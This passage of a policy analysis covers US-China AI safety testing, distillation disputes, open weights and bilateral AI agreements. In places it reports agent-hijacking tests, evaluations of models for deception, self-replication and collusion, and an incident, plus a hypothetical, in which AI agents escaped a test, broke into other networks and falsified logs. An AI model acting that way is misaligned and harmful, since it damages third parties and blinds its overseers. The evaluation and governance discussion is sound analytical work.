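On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. This rating depends on which tasks are included. A Chinese institute that used the same formula with more mathematics and fewer hacking puzzles would find a smaller gap.

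### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the capability of American models using versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their external filters switched off. It measured safeguards using American models with the filters on, as the public gets them. In both cases, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters.

That is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker could do, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters. But the American scores reflect filters as well as training, so the comparison is a poor measure of how carefully Z.ai trained its model to refuse. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own online service might also have performed differently.

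GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved writing working attack code, where the prompts did not state a malicious purpose. A laboratory could therefore rate the model's cyber safeguards as fairly good or nonexistent, depending on which of the two tests it used. GLM-5.2 was less vulnerable to agent hijacking than DeepSeek had been in 2025. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against it, but CAISI's software hijacked it sooner than closed American models when searching for attacks tailored to each model.

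Two weeks later, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. One exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this shows that K3 can attack a small, weakly protected company once someone has given it a way in, but not that it could break into a well-guarded one.

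The two reports also give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in the earlier report and 24 per cent in the joint one. Neither report explains the difference. It does not affect the ranking, because K3 scored 32 per cent, but it shows that even close partners' results can differ by two or three points. If a treaty set a limit of 23 per cent, GLM-5.2 would have met it only in the earlier report.

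### Shanghai's tests of frontier risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory asks a different question from CAISI. In July 2025, its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. It put each result in a green, yellow or red zone. The yellow line between the first two zones is an early warning, and the red line between the last two marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable.

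No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception.

Two months later CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were well behind American ones at cyber tasks. The two findings are compatible, because a model can trail its rivals while all of them remain below a danger threshold. Results like Shanghai's may be more useful for an international agreement, since a government would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, whoever made it. CAISI's comparison does not set a score at which anyone should act. But Shanghai's zones are useful only if the thresholds between them are well chosen, and another laboratory could put the same model in a different zone by choosing different thresholds.

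Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 version, also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), updated five of the seven areas and made the cyber scenarios harder. Some of its tests differ from what a Western reader might expect from their names. Its persuasion test measures how well one model can persuade another, which may be a poor guide to how well a model persuades people. For uncontrolled AI research, the paper examines how agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. Google DeepMind's threshold for machine-learning research is aimed more at models that could greatly speed up AI development, so a model might be safe by one of these measures and alarming by the other.

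Chinese assessments have since reported greater risk. In August 2026 Concordia reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is broadly consistent with K3's successful attack in the British and American tests, but Concordia's indices combine different tests, so they don't independently measure the same thing.

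### Open weights let outsiders test without permission

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai because the weights were on Hugging Face. It downloaded them and ran the model on Nvidia chips in its own cloud account. Anyone with enough hardware can do the same, and can also retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, although CAISI did not try this. Testers who run the model themselves also keep their questions secret from the developer.

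Chinese evaluators have no such access to the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private and do not offer their services in mainland China. A Shanghai laboratory that reached one of these models through an intermediary would test the public version, with its filters on, and send its questions to an American company's servers. If the filters blocked half of the hacking tasks, the laboratory might rate the model weak at hacking while CAISI, using the unfiltered version, rated it strong. TC260 complains in Framework 3.0 that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, though it also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of open ones.

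Open weights allow outside testing only after the developer publishes them, which may be long after the company has begun using the model internally. When CAISI and UK AISI reported their results on K3, Moonshot had released the model as a service but had not yet published its weights. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, which made K3's overall rating less certain. A Chinese company could also stop publishing its best models, and outside testers would then know as little about them as Chinese testers know about American ones.

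Separate AI stacks have not caused testers much trouble so far. CAISI ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on American chips and reproduced some of their developers' scores. If Chinese developers start building models that run well only on Huawei's Ascend chips, a Western laboratory would have to adapt them for Nvidia hardware or obtain Ascends, which US export guidance discourages. A low score might then reflect a bad adaptation, and the laboratory would need the developer's own results to check.

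### What joint testing would need

Western governments have a forum for agreeing on evaluation methods, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluating AI. China was not a founding member, and CnAISDA's contacts with the institutes do not give it membership.

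Some Chinese experts want closer ties. Zhou Bowen suggested exploring international mutual recognition of evaluation results at his working group's first meeting in March 2026. A report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese body close to the CAC, proposed shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Mutual recognition would be a large step because Washington would accept a Shanghai result without rerunning the test.

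The two governments discussed a more modest plan in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging documents could show each side what the other means by "loss of control" or "self-replication", but it would not show whether they would get the same score for the same model.

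To find out whether their safety evaluations measure the same things, Chinese and Western evaluators would have to run the same test on the same model. They could begin with open models from each country, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which neither side needs permission to use. They could use ExploitBench, which is public, so neither side would reveal secret tasks. The two teams would agree on the version of each model, the prompts, the agent software and the limit of 300 messages per task that CAISI already uses, then run the test separately and exchange full logs. If CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 22 per cent and the Shanghai team scored it at 35 per cent, they should be able to use the logs to find which difference in method was responsible. The teams could then repeat the test in Chinese.

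Biological tests would be much harder to share, because a good set of questions can serve as a guide to making a weapon. Governments also keep some cyber tests secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reports that a June 2026 executive order began setting up a classified US process for cyber evaluations. For such tests, each side could describe its method and report the result without sharing the test itself, but the other side would have to trust the report.

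Asia Society also finds that, in both countries, the people who know most about testing often lack authority, and the officials who have authority lack that expertise. CAISI can test a model but does not decide whether it is released, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute. Diplomats could therefore agree to an exchange that no laboratory had orders to carry out, or researchers could agree on a protocol that no regulator used.

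Bessent's phrase "before their release" creates another difficulty, because outsiders need a company's consent to test a model properly until its weights are published. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI is likely to give an unreleased flagship model to the other country's government, so each country would probably have to test its own models and report the results. If a Chinese developer later published the weights, CAISI could rerun the tests to see whether the original report was honest. Chinese evaluators could check a report on a closed American model this way only if its developer gave them access to the version the Americans had tested.

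## How do open weights and distillation carry capabilities between the stacks?

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Chinese developers can do this with a closed American model by collecting its answers, without the help from the American company that Chinese evaluators need to test the model properly. Open weights are a more direct channel, because anyone who downloads them has the whole model. Both channels can carry capabilities between the stacks without any chips crossing a border, so a count of each country's chips would not reflect these transfers.

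### Moving an open model to other chips

A model's weights are a list of numbers that comes with a description of how to combine them. The numbers do not depend on Nvidia hardware. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can download in an hour and a half.

Engineers may have to convert an open-weight model to a different number format before running it on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek published V3 in an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910C doesn't support directly, so Huawei's engineers ran a 16-bit version, which doubles the size to about 1,340 gigabytes. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 11 chips, whereas five of Nvidia's H200s can hold the 8-bit original. Engineers can shrink the model again by converting it to 8-bit whole numbers, but they then have to check that its answers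 are still as good. Huawei designed the newer Ascend 950 to handle 8-bit floating point, so conversion should matter less in future.

The engineers also need a fast Ascend version of every operation the model uses. Huawei's CANN software supplies the common ones, and its PyTorch adapter can call them. If the model's designers invented a new operation, someone has to write it for Ascend. The engineers then divide the model among the chips and compare its answers with those from Nvidia hardware, because small rounding differences can add up over a long answer.

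Training a model on Ascend chips is much harder than running a finished one on them. Training requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks, and DeepSeek gave up on training R2 this way. But a Chinese developer can train on Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia and then serve customers from Ascends in China. For now, the split in chips slows the movement of finished models between the stacks but does not stop it.

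### Learning from probabilities or from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation in a 2015 paper, and developers now use two main versions of it. Both depend on how a language model writes. Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Asked for the capital of Australia, a strong "teacher" model might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 7 per cent and Melbourne 3 per cent.

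If the developer can see those probabilities, it can train the "student" model to match all of them. It adjusts the student to minimise

− Σ p(teacher) × log p(student),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the developer adds up the result for every position in the answer. The total is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns that Canberra is right and also that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

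A developer that sees only the teacher's text knows that the answer was "Canberra". It minimises

− log p(student) for the token the teacher wrote,

again added up over every position. This is ordinary language-model training on text that happens to come from another model. If the developer asked the question thousands of times, the answers would come back in roughly the teacher's proportions and the student would learn much the same thing. With one answer per question, it gets far less information from each query.

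The first version requires the teacher's probabilities and, in its simple form, the same vocabulary in both models. A developer has both when it distills its own large model into a smaller one, which is common practice. Anyone can run an open model and read its probabilities. Services such as Claude mostly return only text, so an American laboratory could learn more from each GLM-5.2 answer than Z.ai could from each Claude answer.

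Distillation works best for skills that the answers display step by step. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples written mostly by its own R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error. Distillation can also use few examples. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for a Qwen model.

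Distillation is poor at transferring facts that never come up in the original model's answers and abilities that need a larger network than the student model has. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese groups of distillation but conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation would end up waiting for others' breakthroughs.

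### Why compute thresholds miss it

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Suppose that one developer had all of them, that each answer was 2,000 tokens long, and that the developer trained on each answer once. Suppose also that its student had 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3. Only the 16 million comes from Anthropic, and the rest are assumptions. The training data would be

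16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens,

and the training would take

6 × 37 billion × 32 billion ≈ 7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is about 0.2 per cent of the estimated compute for training V3. A cluster of 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the limit in the November rule on remote access, would finish in less than seven hours at 40 per cent efficiency. If the answers were ten times as long and the developer went through them four times, the total would be about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, still below 10²⁴, the lowest of the proposed treaty caps.

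The student has to be a competent model before distillation begins, and a regulator could count the compute used in that earlier training. But if that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the cap were 10²⁵, distillation would barely change the total. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would add only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, assuming the teacher has 500 billion active parameters, which is a guess. Most of the compute behind the transferred skill went into training the teacher, which the student's developer did not do. A regulator could add the teacher's training to the student's total, but would then have to know where the student's data came from. It would also need a rule for models trained on web pages that contain AI-written text.

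Epoch AI's figures show that training compute is only loosely related to ability. The last column of the table gives scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
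| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have applied to the two American models but not the two Chinese ones, although all four score within a few points of each other. Epoch calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The table can't show how much of the Chinese models' efficiency came from distillation, because better data and designs also reduce the compute a model needs.

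Some uses of a teacher do take a lot of computing. A developer can have the teacher write exercises or grade the student's attempts, and the student then learns by trial and error, which may take many attempts per exercise. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The argument is reasonable for trial-and-error training but weak for training on finished answers, as the example above shows.

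### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI raised the issue in Congress first. According to Taipei Times (2026), the company told the House Select Committee on China in a 12 February memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' capabilities, using methods designed to avoid detection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It said the companies focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

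The US government added its own accusation on 23 April, when Kratsios told federal agencies that groups based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

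Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. The agencies also alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

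Anthropic published new figures that week and now accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists Anthropic's numbers for five of them. These totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table gives daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges claimed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
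|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On the same assumptions, training on all of Alibaba's exchanges would take about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 2 per cent of V3's compute.

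On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of copying its models' capabilities and said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign but tied only a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, for their newest models. That report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has publicly verified it.

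### The replies

Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September figures. PC Gamer reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" and that the Chinese embassy in Washington had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander".

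Other Chinese responses defended distillation. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that the whole industry uses it and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment (The Straits Times).

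Both positions have some basis. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely distil their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The dispute is therefore mostly about breach of contract and concealment. No court has yet settled the main claims.

### What independent evidence shows

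Some Chinese developers have published papers about training on the outputs of American models, so outsiders can confirm the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. A 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used plans generated by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate several AI agents. The documents also show that Beijing encourages distillation for industrial use, but they don't show that it tells companies to copy American models.

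The scale of the alleged campaigns is much harder to confirm. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and to specific researchers at DeepSeek. This is more detailed than a bare accusation, but Anthropic holds the logs and no outsider has published a check of them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. According to The Stack, eight outside researchers have published findings that implicate Kimi models and GLM-5.2. Similar outputs alone would be weak evidence, since a model can learn another model's patterns from text on the web. Even a genuine log shows only that someone collected answers, not how much a later model gained from them.

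A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Public evidence supports the claim that distillation is widespread, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause.

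A better test may come from Anthropic's new safeguards, which the company said in October had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation were the main cause, Chinese models trained since then should fall further behind. The results will be harder to interpret if developers switched to OpenAI's models, as The Information's sources say they did. Anthropic admits that the safeguards also forced some customers to rewrite software. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies must trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

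### How far open models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They were 8 points behind on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model at cyber tasks in October, and it matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The joint British and American tests in July also found Kimi K3 clearly behind the best American models. Popular benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models in general. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two.

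One would expect a short, steady lag if Chinese developers were copying, but it would also appear if they weren't. A follower can read published papers, hire experienced people and skip experiments that failed for others. Training methods also improve everywhere, so each level of ability takes less compute to reach.

Release dates complicate the comparison further, because safety testing before release can make the measured lag shorter than the real one. If an American company finishes a model in January but holds it back for safety tests until April, a Chinese model released in June appears to be two months behind when the true gap is five.

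### What this means for an agreement

The lag also gives a rough idea of how long one side's restraint would last. Suppose American companies agreed not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills, while Chinese developers remained free to publish. On Epoch's cyber estimate, anyone could download a similar model six or seven months later. That may be enough time to fix much of the vulnerable software, but the capability would still become public. Anthropic has already warned that GLM-5.3 rivals its Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same would happen in reverse if Beijing restricted Chinese releases and American companies kept publishing, though OpenAI's gpt-oss has scored below the best Chinese open models.

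Customers who can use a closed model may be able to distil it, so an agreement that capped training in China but ignored access to American services would leave this channel open. Limiting access to a model should help, but it isn't a complete defence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports only one case of misuse involving the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case was distillation.

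Distillation may also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. External filters run on the provider's servers, so a student model trained on the answers doesn't acquire them. The student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and a developer collecting useful answers has reason to discard those. The developer can add its own safeguards, though, and GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" is too strong as a general rule. However, if the weights are open, any user can train the refusals away.

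Nobody can recall published weights. If OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can change the model or switch it off for every customer. Moonshot can publish a corrected version of an open model, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. A government could punish Moonshot, but that would not get the copies back. An agreement covering open models would therefore have to rely on testing and a decision about release before the weights are published.

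### What openness gives back

An agreement that restricted open weights would mean losing real benefits. Anyone can test an open model or adapt it to a small language, and a company that runs its own copy does not have to send confidential data abroad or worry that a foreign supplier will cut it off. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so quickly. Open models can also help with security. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, according to The Stack.

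Western researchers have also learned from methods that Chinese developers publish with their models. In 2024 DeepSeek described group relative policy optimisation, a technique in which the model generates several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. It saves memory and computing because it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good each answer is. Hugging Face added the technique to its free training software, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, used it to improve one of its open models. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into versions of Meta's Llama and published the results, so capabilities have moved from the Chinese stack to the American one through both open weights and distillation.

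Most of these benefits come from models that pose little danger of catastrophe. A narrow rule could restrict the release of weights only when a model passes an agreed threshold for a capability such as autonomous hacking. The US and Chinese governments would first have to agree on the test, and they would probably disagree about the threshold, because most of the leading open models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American.

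## What have the two governments agreed, and can any of it be checked?

Between 2024 and December 2026, the two governments produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an understanding about military decisions, which only the American side has described. None of these limits a model, a chip or a training run, and an agreed test with a threshold for dangerous hacking would go well beyond them. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed also differ in several places.

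### From Geneva to Beijing

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold formal government discussions on AI. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems, but the two sides did not make clear what form the discussions would take, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

The delegations met in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American team arrived with high hopes and raised the danger of AI escaping human control. The Chinese team treated this as an academic worry and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. Both men served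 under Biden, and a Chinese participant might explain the failure differently. On their account, the dispute over chips was already hindering talks about models.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding in Peru that November. They agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The Los Angeles Times describes a broader promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the narrower version is closer to the official statement. An AI system that scanned radar data for incoming missiles and advised a president would break the broader promise but not the narrower one.

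The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, answering a question at a press briefing on 19 May, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said so. The ministry gave no date or agenda.

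### Two versions of the September agreement

The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Xi came to Washington for a summit, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The table draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

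| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is cosmetic for now, since the administration uses the two terms for the same thing. It could matter in a dispute, because "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. A government that did not want to report an accident with an ordinary model could say the model was not superintelligence.

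Neither text defines an incident, which is a larger gap. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) points out that the White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but they listed this separately.

A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time had been very short and the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The post came from Yuyuan Tantian, the account that had attacked the H20 a year earlier. According to the post, the channel still needed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that failed to report. Neither government has publicly proposed a penalty for failing to report.

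### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

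Suppose a commander approves an air operation, and over the next hour an AI system picks 200 targets and drones strike them without further approval. This satisfies the version about major actions, because a human launched the operation, but violates the version about any military decision, because no human approved the individual strikes. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander must approve each strike, and notes that the American administration has not answered it.

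The Chinese foreign ministry's account is even more general. According to the ministry, Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but its account mentions no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Beijing has not contradicted Bessent in any of these reports, but his word is the only public evidence that Xi agreed to anything about military decisions.

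### Did the November session take place?

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the first session of the dialogue. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. About ten days later the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the two sides had formally confirmed the next session for 27 November. No other outlet seems to have given that date, but in a Caixin article on 24 November, Abiri (2026) still wrote of the dialogue as upcoming, and the caption said it was set for that month.

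As of 4 December, there appears to be no public report that the session took place. The governments may have met without announcing it. Their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry disclosed the meeting only six days later, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Or they may have postponed the session, since relations had soured over the new US rule on rented computing.

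The incident channel is in a similar state. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted in September that the White House gave no starting date. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, and neither government has announced a contact point, a test call or a notification. The channel is therefore best treated as promised but not known to be working. Trump and Xi have another chance to announce progress in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

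### What each promise would take to check

| Commitment | What is promised | What would be a breach | Evidence the other side could obtain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement (November 2024) | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Letting a system launch without a human decision | Published doctrine and intelligence reports, but no inspections | None announced |
| Dialogue (May and September 2026) | Talks on AI risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November | Refusing to meet | Direct, since each side knows whether the other came | None announced |
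| Incident channel (September 2026) | A means of communicating about AI incidents | Never setting it up; no duty to report has been published | A test call, or later discovery of an incident the other side kept quiet | None announced |
| Exchange of testing practices (Bessent, November 2026) | An American expectation, so perhaps nothing | Unclear | The documents received, but not whether laboratories follow them | None announced |
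| Humans in military decisions (reported by Bessent, November 2026) | A human role in "any" decision or in "major" actions | Depends on which version applies | Intelligence at best, since approvals stay inside the military | None announced |

A government can easily check whether the other side attended the dialogue, but it learns little about AI safety from that. The military promises matter more and are much harder to check. A Chinese officer watching an American missile launch could not tell whether a person or a program had ordered it. The order and any record of who approved it would be on a classified American network. An inspector with full access to that network might still find that an officer had approved every recommendation within two seconds, and would have to decide whether that counted as human control.

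Compute governance offers almost no help in checking the promises made so far, because a program that recommends targets can run on a handful of chips. The promises also concern how people use AI, which chip counts and customer records do not show.

A promise can be useful even if nobody can check it. Neither Trump nor Xi has an obvious reason to give up his control over nuclear weapons, so the 2024 statement may hold because both want what it describes. The incentives are different in conventional war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Commanders under that pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions humans must make. The temptation to remove humans from decisions is therefore stronger under Bessent's understanding than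 under the nuclear statement, and the understanding is also more loosely worded.

### How the incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack, and the agent escapes the test environment, gets onto the internet and enters the network of a hospital in Guangzhou. Something similar happened within the American stack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington would need four things to tell Beijing about the Guangzhou intrusion.

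Washington would first have to find out about the intrusion. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A deadline of 24 hours after discovery, for example, would help only if the company discovered the intrusion promptly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents did the same in this case, the hospital might notice the intrusion before the company did.

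Some people in both countries favour such reporting. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act before the federal government. California could require companies to report to it, but Washington would still have to decide what to pass on to Beijing.

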